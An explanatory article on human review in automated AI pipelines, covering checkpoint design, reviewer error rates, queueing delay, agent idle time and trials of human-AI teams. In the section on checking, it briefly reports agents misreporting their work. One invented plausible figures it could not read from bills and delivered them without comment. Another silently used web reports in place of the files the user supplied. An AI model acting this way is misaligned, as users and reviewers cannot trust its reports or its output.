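# Keeping humans in the loop of automated AI pipelines: effort, speed and quality

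## What keeping a human in the loop means

An AI pipeline is a series of steps, most of them done by AI, that turns an input into a finished output or action. An insurer's pipeline may turn a claim into a payment, and a software company's may turn a bug report into a code change. Some pipelines run from start to finish on their own, while those with a human in the loop stop at one or more points to wait for a person. A checkpoint is a fixed point where work stops for a person, and the reviewer is the person who checks, corrects or approves what the AI produced.

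Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human's job was to prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, it was to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, it was to provide input that helped train the model. These jobs now often fall to the user of an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions by itself. The jobs can conflict. For example, a user who clicks "allow" forty times an hour may prevent very little harm despite authorising many actions.

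### A claims pipeline, step by step

A simple pipeline for insurance claims has four steps:

1. It reads the claim. Software turns the customer's form and invoices into text and picks out the policy number, the date and the amount.
2. It classifies the claim. A model compares these details with the policy and settles what kind of loss this is, whether the policy covers it and whether anything suggests fraud.
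3. It drafts a decision. A model works out the payment and writes a letter that accepts or refuses the claim.
4. It sends the letter and, where there is one, the payment.

A person could step in after any of these, or before the first. The German insurer Allianz runs two pipelines that differ on this point. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes one of them, Project Nemo, which started in Australia in July 2025 and handles small claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. It uses seven AI agents. A planner starts the process, a "cyber" agent looks after data security, and others check the coverage, the weather on the day, signs of fraud and the amount due. The last agent summarizes all this for a human claims handler, who makes the payment decision on every claim.

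In German pet insurance, by contrast, 49.7% of claims in 2025 went through fully automatically, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. The system sends a case to a human expert when it is uncertain.

A person can also work with AI on a single step. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a model on past warranty claims to propose a corrective action from a customer's complaint and its cause. Adjusters use the proposal to approve claims faster. In about 80% of the cases they evaluated, the researchers found that the proposal nearly matched the action on record. They did not have the model make financial predictions, partly because a narrow task is easier to supervise.

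### Kinds of human input

People can give a pipeline quite different things, and "human review" often covers all of them.

| Input | Example in the claims pipeline | Does the pipeline wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | A manager sets the rule that any claim above a certain sum goes to a handler | No, this happens before the run |
| Choosing between options | The model offers "storm damage" and "wear and tear", and a handler picks one | Yes |
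| Correcting | A handler changes a misread amount from 2,500 to 250 | Yes |
| Approving | A handler allows or refuses the payment | Yes |
| Auditing afterwards | A supervisor rereads a random tenth of last month's letters | No |

The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) divides human feedback into judgments of quality, direct corrections, guidance, and implicit feedback, which the agent infers from what the user does. A bare approval is the least informative of these because the pipeline's owner learns only that a person found the output acceptable, whereas a correction also supplies the right answer.

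Software for building agents includes these options. LangChain, a company that makes such software, lets developers list the actions that need a person's decision, such as writing to a file. When the agent proposes one of these actions, the program halts and saves its state. The person can then approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or reply if the agent has asked a question. A request to allow a single action is called an approval prompt. Because the program saves its state, the run doesn't break if nobody answers, and it can sit idle overnight without anyone noticing.

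The same pipeline can run with different amounts of human input. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23-stage pipeline that turns a research idea into a paper. Users can let it run alone, approve every stage, or choose something in between, such as having it pause only at the literature screening, the experiment design and the final quality review. Another setting pauses the run only when the system estimates that its own uncertainty is high.

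Unlike the other forms of human involvement, auditing comes too late to prevent an error in the item being checked. People check a random share of finished outputs, called an audit sample, to estimate how often the pipeline goes wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives 10% of decision logs as an example in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It wants the sample to contain both positive and negative outcomes. An insurer that audited only its refusals, for example, would miss the claims it should not have paid.

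### Waiting for a person, or letting one interrupt

Under the test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution. Such a person is a "gate". If the process runs by default and the person can only stop or change it, the person is a "switch", usually described as "on the loop".

If a refusal letter stays in a handler's queue until the handler releases it, the sign-off is a gate, however routine it becomes. If the letter goes out at five o'clock unless the handler stops it, the handler has a switch instead. The handler may do the same reading in both cases, but if the handler falls ill, the first letter stays in the queue and the second goes out on time. A switch also works only if the person notices a reason to use it. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) gives the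 example of customer-service supervisors who watch live transcripts of AI conversations and, without a prompt from the system, transfer a chat to a human colleague when they see fit.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds people "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall performance, and compares the three arrangements. Control in the loop is the strongest and the slowest, and reviewers start to rubber-stamp decisions when volume is heavy. Control on the loop keeps the pipeline fast but depends on people staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades. People over the loop can cover any number of cases, but they learn late about harm to an individual. The book recommends combining the three according to the stakes.

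The same person can be a gate for one decision and a switch for another. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. Similarly, a claims handler might have to approve every payment but have only the option to change the classification. The question "Is there a human in the loop?" can therefore be answered only for a specific decision.

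*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) points out that in many systems labelled human-in-the-loop, people still make the decisions and the AI only informs them, an arrangement it calls "AI in the loop". Insurance Copilot, another Allianz tool, fits this description. It flags factors an adjuster might miss, and the adjuster verifies the information and makes the final decision. But if the adjuster accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine made it, the decision is in effect automated, as the EDPS argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). This will not show up in an organisation chart, but it might show up in a record of how often adjusters depart from the recommendation and whether they were right to do so.

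### Effort, delay, throughput and quality

Effort is the working time people spend on the pipeline, measured in person-minutes or money. Delay is the elapsed time a human step adds, including time spent waiting for the person. Throughput is the number of items the pipeline finishes in a given time. Quality here is the share of finished outputs that are right.

Effort and delay can change independently. If a claim reaches the handler's queue at 5:30 p.m. and the handler opens it at 9 the next morning, approving it takes two minutes of work but the claim has waited more than fifteen hours. A handler on the night shift would remove nearly all of that delay without shortening the review, although the insurer would have to pay for the shift.

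Whether a human checkpoint reduces throughput depends on how much work arrives. A handler with six hours a day for reviews, at two minutes each, can finish 180 claims. If 150 arrive, the checkpoint delays each claim but does not reduce throughput. If a storm brings 400 a day, the handler still finishes 180 and the backlog grows by 220 daily. The checkpoint may also add effort and delay without improving quality. If the handler approves everything unread, the letters go out exactly as the AI wrote them.

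Allianz reports that a claim in its Project Nemo gets from filing to the final human review in less than five minutes, while processing as a whole takes hours or up to a day. Processing used to take four days or more, or around seven days according to the company's other account. Allianz does not break down the remaining hours, which could include the wait for a handler, the handler's own work and the payment. Since the AI steps take only minutes, faster AI would hardly shorten the customer's wait.

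### Missed errors, false alarms and new errors

A check can fail by letting a wrong output through or by stopping a correct one. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer or an automated check stops or corrects. An escaped error is a wrong output that leaves the pipeline uncorrected. A false alarm is a correct output or a safe action that the check stops.

The catch rate means little by itself, since a handler who rejected every letter would score 100%. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it, a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". That paper borrows the remedy from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. From the catch rate H and the false-alarm rate FA it calculates two numbers:

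sensitivity d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

criterion c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a score on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion measures how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before objecting, so a reviewer with a lower criterion objects more readily.

Two invented handlers, Anna and Ben, each check the same 1,000 draft letters, of which 100 are wrong. Anna catches 80% of the wrong letters and stops 5% of the right ones, while Ben catches 90% and stops 30%. Ben has the higher catch rate but the lower sensitivity, 1.8 against Anna's 2.5. He finds ten more errors than she does but also raises 225 more false alarms, each of which somebody has to sort out. He catches more errors only because his criterion is lower, −0.4 against her 0.4.

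Real figures are less certain than these, because a reviewer may see only a handful of known errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses a standard correction that adds one half to the number of errors caught and one to the total number of errors. A reviewer who catches five out of five then scores 92%, which is a more sensible estimate than 100%.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. The new-error rate is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer makes wrong. If Anna holds back a correct letter for a second opinion, she raises a false alarm, which takes extra time, but if she changes the correct amount to a wrong one, the customer gets the wrong money. If she does this to 2% of the 900 correct letters, 18 wrong letters go out in addition to the 20 she missed. An insurer that counted only the misses would record about half of the 38 errors.

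Catching an error means acting on it as well as spotting it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates monitoring from intervening, which requires authority, skill and an available way to act. A handler who sees that the amount is wrong but has no permission to change it does not raise the catch rate.

Michigan's MIDAS system accused people of unemployment fraud and began seizing their tax refunds and wages without any human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93% of these accusations to be wrong. Among accusations in which a human reviewer had taken part, 44% were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean measure of the reviewers' effect.

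### What people are there for besides quality

Crootof and her co-authors list nine reasons a regulator might want a person in the loop, and correcting errors is only one of them. Others include giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the people it affects, taking over when the system breaks down, and protecting jobs. Sometimes the person is there to slow the process down, and a faster reviewer would defeat that purpose.

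Accountability is probably the reason companies give most readily. Allianz says that responsibility for a Nemo payout always rests with a claims professional. That is fair if the professional has the information, time and power to decide otherwise. If not, the person may become what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure and shielding the system and the people who designed it. Legal duty is a related reason. EU law, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

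The last major reason is feedback. Liu and colleagues designed their research pipeline to adjust to its user's past decisions by pausing more often at stages where the researcher tends to overrule it and less often where the researcher nearly always agrees. A review can therefore be worthwhile even if it rarely changes the item at hand, provided that someone records the correction and uses it. However, the EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design fault and should not go into production until its makers have fixed it.

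Whoever designs a pipeline has to decide when an additional human step is worthwhile. This means weighing the errors it prevents, the harm they would have done, and any accountability or feedback it adds against the effort, the delay and the new errors it brings. The balance depends on the checks already in place. A second handler who rereads every approved payment can catch only the errors the first one missed, and needs about as long to do it. The balance also depends on the case. A second reading may not be justified for a $200 claim for spoiled food, but it may well be for the refusal of a claim for a burnt-down house.

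## What human involvement costs in working time and delay

The two minutes a claims handler spends reading a draft letter are only part of the effort of reviewing it. The handler has to get back into the case before reading, and if the letter is wrong, somebody has to put it right. A fuller count is:

effort per item = time to read and decide + time to regain context + (share of items that need rework × time per rework)

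Suppose reading a letter takes two minutes, regaining context takes one, and one letter in ten needs ten minutes of correction. The average is then 2 + 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 minutes per letter, so a handler with six hours a day can review 90 letters. An insurer that had timed only the reading would expect 180 and hire half the handlers it needed.

### Measuring effort

The time a reviewer needs to regain context is easy to miss because much of it falls outside the review. A programmer who breaks off from a difficult bug to answer an approval prompt may click "allow" within ten seconds and then need several minutes to find her place again. Batching ten prompts would reduce her effort, since she would lose her place only once, but the agent that sent the first prompt would have to wait until the tenth arrived.

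A pipeline's owner can measure delay and estimate working time by logging when the pipeline requested a decision, when the person opened the item and when they decided. The time from request to decision is the delay, and the time from opening to decision is roughly the working time. The second figure will be too high if the person does something else while the item is open.

People who work with agents all day don't have a clear start and finish for each task. A researcher at METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, estimated their working time from the messages they had typed to Claude Code, a coding agent. The "time savings factor" is the estimated time for the same task without AI divided by this working time. Some agents start other agents, and their messages can look just like a person's. The researcher checked 100 messages from the most advanced user and found no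 obvious cases of messages from agents mistaken for the user's.

Rework may come months after the review. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) measured such rework at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They counted code that was deleted within 90 days, deleted to fix a bug, or explicitly reversed, as Park (2026) explains in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study. They compared code by the same person, in the same month and directory, and found no difference between agent-written and handwritten code. This is reassuring, but people choose which code to leave to an agent, and they may have corrected some of it before adding it to the codebase.

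### Approvals and reusable corrections

When a claims handler approves a payment, the next claim still needs the same attention. A correction can reduce later work if somebody turns it into something the system can use. If the software keeps misreading one garage's invoices, changing 2,500 to 250 takes a minute and fixes one claim. Writing a rule for that garage might take half an hour, but it saves time after thirty invoices.

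Recording approval time separately from correction time is useful because approvals will take effort for as long as the pipeline runs, while reusable corrections should reduce later effort. If the same mistakes keep coming back, the corrections are probably not reaching the system.

Anthropic's employees have put a lot of work into writing guides for their agents. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the number of guides grew from a few hundred to 8,500. Someone also has to keep them up to date, and the count doesn't show how many of them save time.

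Teams can also reuse decisions. *Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (Lahlou, Caicedo and colleagues, 2026) describes the Socioscope, a project that interviews people from farms, shops, restaurants and other organisations in the food system and uses AI to process the recordings. Over several years, dozens of people have made decisions about definitions and exceptions. When an AI assistant keeps the minutes and a log of these decisions, a newcomer can ask it what the team decided instead of reading through all the records or interrupting a colleague.

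### When checking takes longer than doing

AI can save time on one step of a task and still make the whole task take longer. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded people at work to see how this happens. They set 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance data or building a company's landing page. For each task they hired three qualified freelancers, 48 in all, who could use any tools they liked. A program recorded their keystrokes, clicks and screens, and the researchers grouped these into steps with a language model to compare how different people did the same task.

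About a quarter of the freelancers used AI. Those who used it for help with a particular step, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. Those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower.

The slowdown figure comes from very few people. If 24.5% of the 48 used AI, and three quarters of those used it for assistance, only about three handed over a whole task. They also chose to hand it over, and Wang and colleagues suggest that people who did this tended to know less about the task, which would have slowed them down anyway. So the 17.7% is a poor guide to what another team should expect.

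The recordings are better evidence of where the time went. Freelancers who used AI for assistance worked much as usual. Their workflow was a 76.8% match with that of freelancers without AI, compared with an 84.0% match among the unaided freelancers themselves. For those who handed the task to AI, the match fell to 40.3%. They spent their time finding files, writing to the AI, reading its drafts and debugging its programs.

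Reviewing work can take longer than doing it because someone who does a task by hand checks it along the way. A person who types figures into a spreadsheet sees each one as it goes in. If a program fills the spreadsheet, someone who doesn't know how the figures got there has to check them all at the end.

The errors can also be hard to see. In one task, an agent had to take figures from pictures of bills but could not read them, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a finished spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. To catch this, a reviewer would have to compare the entries with the bills, which is most of the work of typing them in. Another agent could not get the numbers out of company reports supplied by the user, so it looked for reports on the web instead. A reviewer would first have to notice that the figures came from different files.

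Human work can also take far less time than it saves. One agent failed a data-analysis task because it got stuck finding the right files. When a person found them first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, and 68.7% faster than the person working alone.

### The price of human feedback

The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. Running an open-source agent on the same tasks cost $0.94 or $2.39 per task, depending on the language model. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task, and the checker charges the same rate, each check costs about $2.48, more than running the agent with either model.

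Such a pipeline would still be a bargain if the agent's work were usually right. But the agents in the study, which used models from 2025 and earlier, succeeded much less often than the freelancers did. Suppose that checking takes 30% as long as doing and that a person has to redo half of the tasks from scratch. With the dearer agent, the average cost is:

$2.39 + 0.3 × $24.79 + 0.5 × $24.79 = $22.22

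That saves about 10% compared with having a person do everything. If the person had to redo 60% of the tasks, the saving would be nine cents. Even a free agent would save only another $2.39. The total depends almost entirely on how long checking takes and how often the work fails the check.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

The freelancers chose how to use AI, so we can't tell from their speeds how much AI sped them up or slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that avoided this problem. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI.

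In a trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) attributes this partly to the effort of reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Timing reviews is therefore more reliable than asking reviewers, who may be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

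The 19% is now a historical result about the tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) published estimates from a later trial:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

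Both later intervals include zero. The true saving is probably larger than these estimates, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that many developers now rely on AI so much that they refused to work without it, and so could not take part in a comparison. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, in a passage quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

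Developers have also begun to run several agents at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points out. If a developer switches between two tasks for three hours and finishes both, each task takes three hours by the clock. A study that added up these times would record six hours of effort, although the developer worked for only three.

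METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median estimate was that AI had made them three times as fast, while the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR warns in its report on the survey (2026) that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. Because the estimates of 2025 were mistaken, the threefold speed-up is best read as an opinion. The trials and the survey together suggest that AI now saves developers time even after they check its output, but the amount is very uncertain.

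### Waiting in the reviewer's queue

Delay depends on how busy the reviewer is, and it doesn't rise in proportion. Take a reviewer who needs five minutes per item on average and can therefore handle 12 an hour. If items arrive at random, the standard formula for a queue with one server gives:

average time to clear an item = 1 / (items the reviewer can handle per hour − items arriving per hour)

The result is in hours and includes the review itself.

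| Items arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to clear an item |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 120 minutes |

The reviewer spends five minutes on an item in every row. Going from 10 items an hour to 11.5 adds 15% to the reviewer's work and quadruples the delay. Items arrive at random and sometimes bunch up, and the reviewer can clear a bunch only in spare time, which falls from ten minutes an hour to two and a half. Quiet spells don't help much, because the reviewer can't work ahead on items that haven't arrived. At 12 or more items an hour, the queue has no stable average and keeps growing.

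The formula assumes that review times vary a great deal, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average at 11.5 items an hour would be about 62 minutes instead of 120. The formula also assumes that the reviewer works around the clock. A queue close to full capacity takes many working days to settle at its average, so delays in a single shift may be much shorter or longer than the table shows.

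Small changes near capacity can therefore cut waiting time a lot. If better layout cut the average review from five minutes to four, the reviewer could handle 15 items an hour, and with 11.5 items arriving an hour, the average time to clear one would fall from 120 minutes to 17. Sharing a queue also reduces delay. Two reviewers who each receive 11.5 items an hour in separate queues take an average of two hours to clear an item. If they share one queue, they take about an hour with no extra work, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog.

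Rework adds to the reviewer's load when corrected items come back for another review. Suppose 10 new items arrive every hour and the reviewer sends back one in five of all the items they see, including those that have been back before. The reviewer then faces 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 items an hour, which is more than they can handle, although they could keep up with the new items alone.

Keeping reviewers busy all the time leads to long waits. It also poses some risk to quality, since a long queue of similar requests encourages approval fatigue. Leaving reviewers free a fifth of the time keeps the delay short, though it may look like a waste of money on a timesheet.

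### How far faster AI can speed up the pipeline

If an AI works on an item for 60 minutes and a person then works on it for 15, the item takes 75 minutes. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the item takes 6 + 15 = 21 minutes, so the pipeline is only about 3.6 times faster. Even with infinitely fast AI, the item would still take 15 minutes. In computing, this is known as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer.

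The human step takes 15 minutes, which is a fifth of the original 75 minutes but 71% of the 21 minutes the process takes with the faster AI. Doubling the AI's speed again would save three minutes, while cutting the human step by a third would save five. As the AI gets faster, a team gains more from shortening reviews or doing fewer of them, and less from buying a faster model.

Faster AI can make each item take longer if the company uses it to process more items. The person in this pipeline can handle four items an hour. At two items an hour, the queue formula gives an average of 30 minutes for the human step, and the slow AI's 60 minutes bring the total to 90. If the company installs the faster AI and sends 3.5 items an hour through the pipeline, the AI needs only six minutes, but the human step takes two hours on average. The company completes 75% more items, but the total time for each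 rises to an average of 126 minutes.

The Socioscope shows the same limit in a project whose raw material comes from people. Its first phase documented 686 cases in 31 countries, with about 1,430 hours of recordings and 12.6 million words of transcript. Software can transcribe speech much faster than people talk, but checking the transcripts by listening to every recording once would take one person almost 36 forty-hour weeks. Reading the transcripts at 250 words a minute would take 840 hours, and the reader would miss mistakes that can only be caught by listening. Lahlou and colleagues say that coordination, rather than storage or computing power, has historically kept this kind of research small. AI made it possible to process the material, but collecting and managing it cost more because the project was larger.

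Pipelines can also be held up by things other than people. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which coding agents built 11 features for an iPhone app in 14.6 hours. Another agent managed them and approved their plans, so nobody had to stay awake, but the language model was working for only 26% of the time. Blahunka had an agent go through the logs and assign every second to the model, to idle time or to a tool, such as a test, a build or a check in the phone simulator. That agent estimated that about a tenth of the time is in the wrong category.

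The model accounted for about 3.8 hours. If it had been ten times faster and nothing else had changed, the night's work would still have taken about 11.2 hours. Blahunka changed the set-up instead, and the next run produced twice as many features. A team that blamed human checkpoints for every slow run could remove a useful review when the tests were causing the delay.

### Idle agents at Anthropic

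Anthropic's workforce study found that by August 2026, agents that employees had started themselves were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Park reports that the ratio in the research departments was 19 to 1.

To calculate the ratio of agent hours to employee hours, the researchers counted 40 hours a week for each employee and added up the hours of all agents, including those started by other agents. They left out any wait of more than 30 minutes. A ratio of six to one means 240 agent hours per employee per week, which is equivalent to fewer than one and a half agents per employee running around the clock.

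Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That figure may include nights and weekends, which could raise it greatly. The 30-minute limit applies to the count of agent hours, but 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, mentions no such limit in its account of the 80%. For example, an agent that works for two hours and waits for half an hour during the day is idle for 20% of the session. If its last question then goes unanswered for 15 hours because the employee has gone home, the idle share rises to 89%.

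Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, makes the more basic objection that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent, unlike an idle employee, is not paid a salary. Suppose an agent alternates between working for three minutes and needing three minutes of a person's attention. One agent completes 10 rounds an hour and waits half the time. With two agents, the person switches between them without a break, and they complete 20 rounds. With five agents, each works for only three minutes out of every fifteen and waits 80% of the time, but the company loses no output compared with two agents. The total is still 20 rounds because the person has no more time to give.

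Each task is slower, as a round now takes fifteen minutes instead of six. That matters if a customer or a colleague is waiting for the result. Otherwise the idle share mainly indicates that employees have started more agents than they can attend to. Despite the waiting, engineers at Anthropic now each make 5.1 times as many code contributions as in December 2025. *AI-driven Software Development* argues that the amount of generated code is not a meaningful measure of success and recommends others, including lead time, the time from starting a piece of work to delivering it. Lead time would also show whether the waiting does any harm.

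Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents write. They converted the output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

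The agents' weekly output comes to more than six million words. At 250 words a minute, an engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of it, and few people can check computer code or a contract that fast. These figures don't measure how much anyone reads, and much of the output may not need a reader. But in engineering, at least, no one could follow a rule that a person must review everything the agents write, so people have to choose what to look at or rely on automated checks.

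Much of the effort has moved to managing the agents, which the study calls "meta-work". This includes writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing their work, and building dashboards to monitor them. Its share of employees' sessions with Claude rose from about 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These are shares of sessions, not working hours, because an automated classifier estimated them from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%. A company that counted only the minutes spent on approvals would miss all of this work, some of which, such as writing a good guide, should save time later.

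Employees also have to work out which agent to answer first. One engineer complained that agents present trivial requests ("I need my juice box opened") with the same urgency as serious ones. Some employees have built an agent that sorts the other agents' requests. If it sorts them well, urgent requests get answered sooner while trivial ones wait longer, without adding to the person's work.

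## Whether human involvement improves the output

If a reviewer is there to improve quality, the effort and delay are worthwhile only when the output is better than it would have been without the reviewer. Many studies don't show whether it is, because they compare people who have AI with people who don't. That comparison helps a manager decide whether to give staff an AI tool, but deciding whether a pipeline needs a person also requires knowing how well the AI does alone. A sound study therefore compares the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

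### Three arms and a break-even point

Suppose an insurer tries this on 1,000 old claims for which it knows the right decision. The numbers are invented.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Handlers alone | 750 |
| AI alone | 900 |
| Handlers who see the AI's decision and can change it | 850 |

A study without the AI-only arm would correctly report that AI raised the handlers' accuracy by ten points, but it would miss that the insurer would get 50 more decisions right by leaving the handlers out. Researchers call it "augmentation" when the person and AI together outperform the person alone, and "synergy" when they outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

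The handlers lost those 50 decisions even though they corrected many errors. The AI got 100 claims wrong, and they put 40 of them right, a catch rate of 40%. But they also changed 90 of the AI's 900 correct decisions to wrong ones, a new-error rate of 10%. In general:

accuracy with a reviewer = a + (1 − a) × c − a × n

A reviewer improves the output only if c / n is greater than a / (1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the catch rate (counting only errors that the reviewer corrects) and n is the new-error rate. The catch rate must be more than nine times the new-error rate if the AI is right 90% of the time, and more than 99 times if it is right 99% of the time. A reviewer who improves the output now can therefore make it worse once the AI becomes more accurate, even if the reviewer's own performance doesn't decline, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct work to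 spoil.

The formula counts all errors equally, so it undervalues a reviewer who makes a few small errors but stops the most harmful ones.

### What the pooled experiments show

The usual starting point is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, much as a reviewer does at a checkpoint.

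The experiments used different measures, so the researchers converted the results to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the teams scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the person and the AI working alone, but 0.64 above the person alone.

In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. The new analysis draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier one.

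| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. Those in the second row overlap, so the loss has not clearly grown. Leaving out the outliers shrinks the loss to −0.20. The second row is also based on much less evidence than the first, because only about one experiment in eight measured the AI alone.

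Part of the loss may come from the method. When a person and an AI are about equally good, the one that scores higher in a given experiment has probably had some luck, and the team has to beat that lucky score. But this can't be the main explanation, because some teams easily beat the higher score under the same method. In the 2024 analysis, teams beat both the people and the AI by 0.46 when the people were better to begin with, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better.

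The type of task mattered too. In the 2024 analysis, the teams lost 0.27 when they had to decide between fixed options and gained 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating, and the interval for the gain runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so it could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task is clearer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains parts that need human insight and routine parts that the AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between them. In a claims pipeline, this would favour involving people in writing the letter rather than in deciding the payment.

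The newer analysis supports splitting the work, as teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. It also found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, whereas explanations had made no detectable difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues call both findings exploratory, since experiments that split the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

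### Clinicians who kept their own diagnosis

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested 97 clinicians, three quarters of them kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. They randomly assigned the clinicians to work with or without suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. Those in the AI group first gave their own answer, then saw the model's suggestion and could revise. The main measure was whether the right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three.

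Clinicians got 37.2% of the cases right without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone got 77.1%. The AI thus raised the clinicians' accuracy by about 20 points, but involving them made the results about 20 points less accurate than GPT-5's alone.

The loss came mainly from clinicians not taking good advice. Of the 178 answers where the clinician was wrong at first and the model was right, clinicians corrected 85 and stayed wrong on 93. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. These clinicians would have done better if they had trusted the model more, but they could hardly have known that from a single case.

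The trial also shows why a before-and-after comparison can't replace a control group. Clinicians in the AI group got only 25.4% right before they saw any suggestions, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. They may have put less work into a first answer because they could change it later. Their accuracy rose by 32 percentage points after they saw the suggestions, but ended only 20 points above the control group's.

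Two other trials had the same order of results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave doctors a language model to consult as they liked and found almost no benefit. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used a more structured collaboration in which the clinician and the AI assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed.

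| Trial | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 16 points above clinicians alone |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

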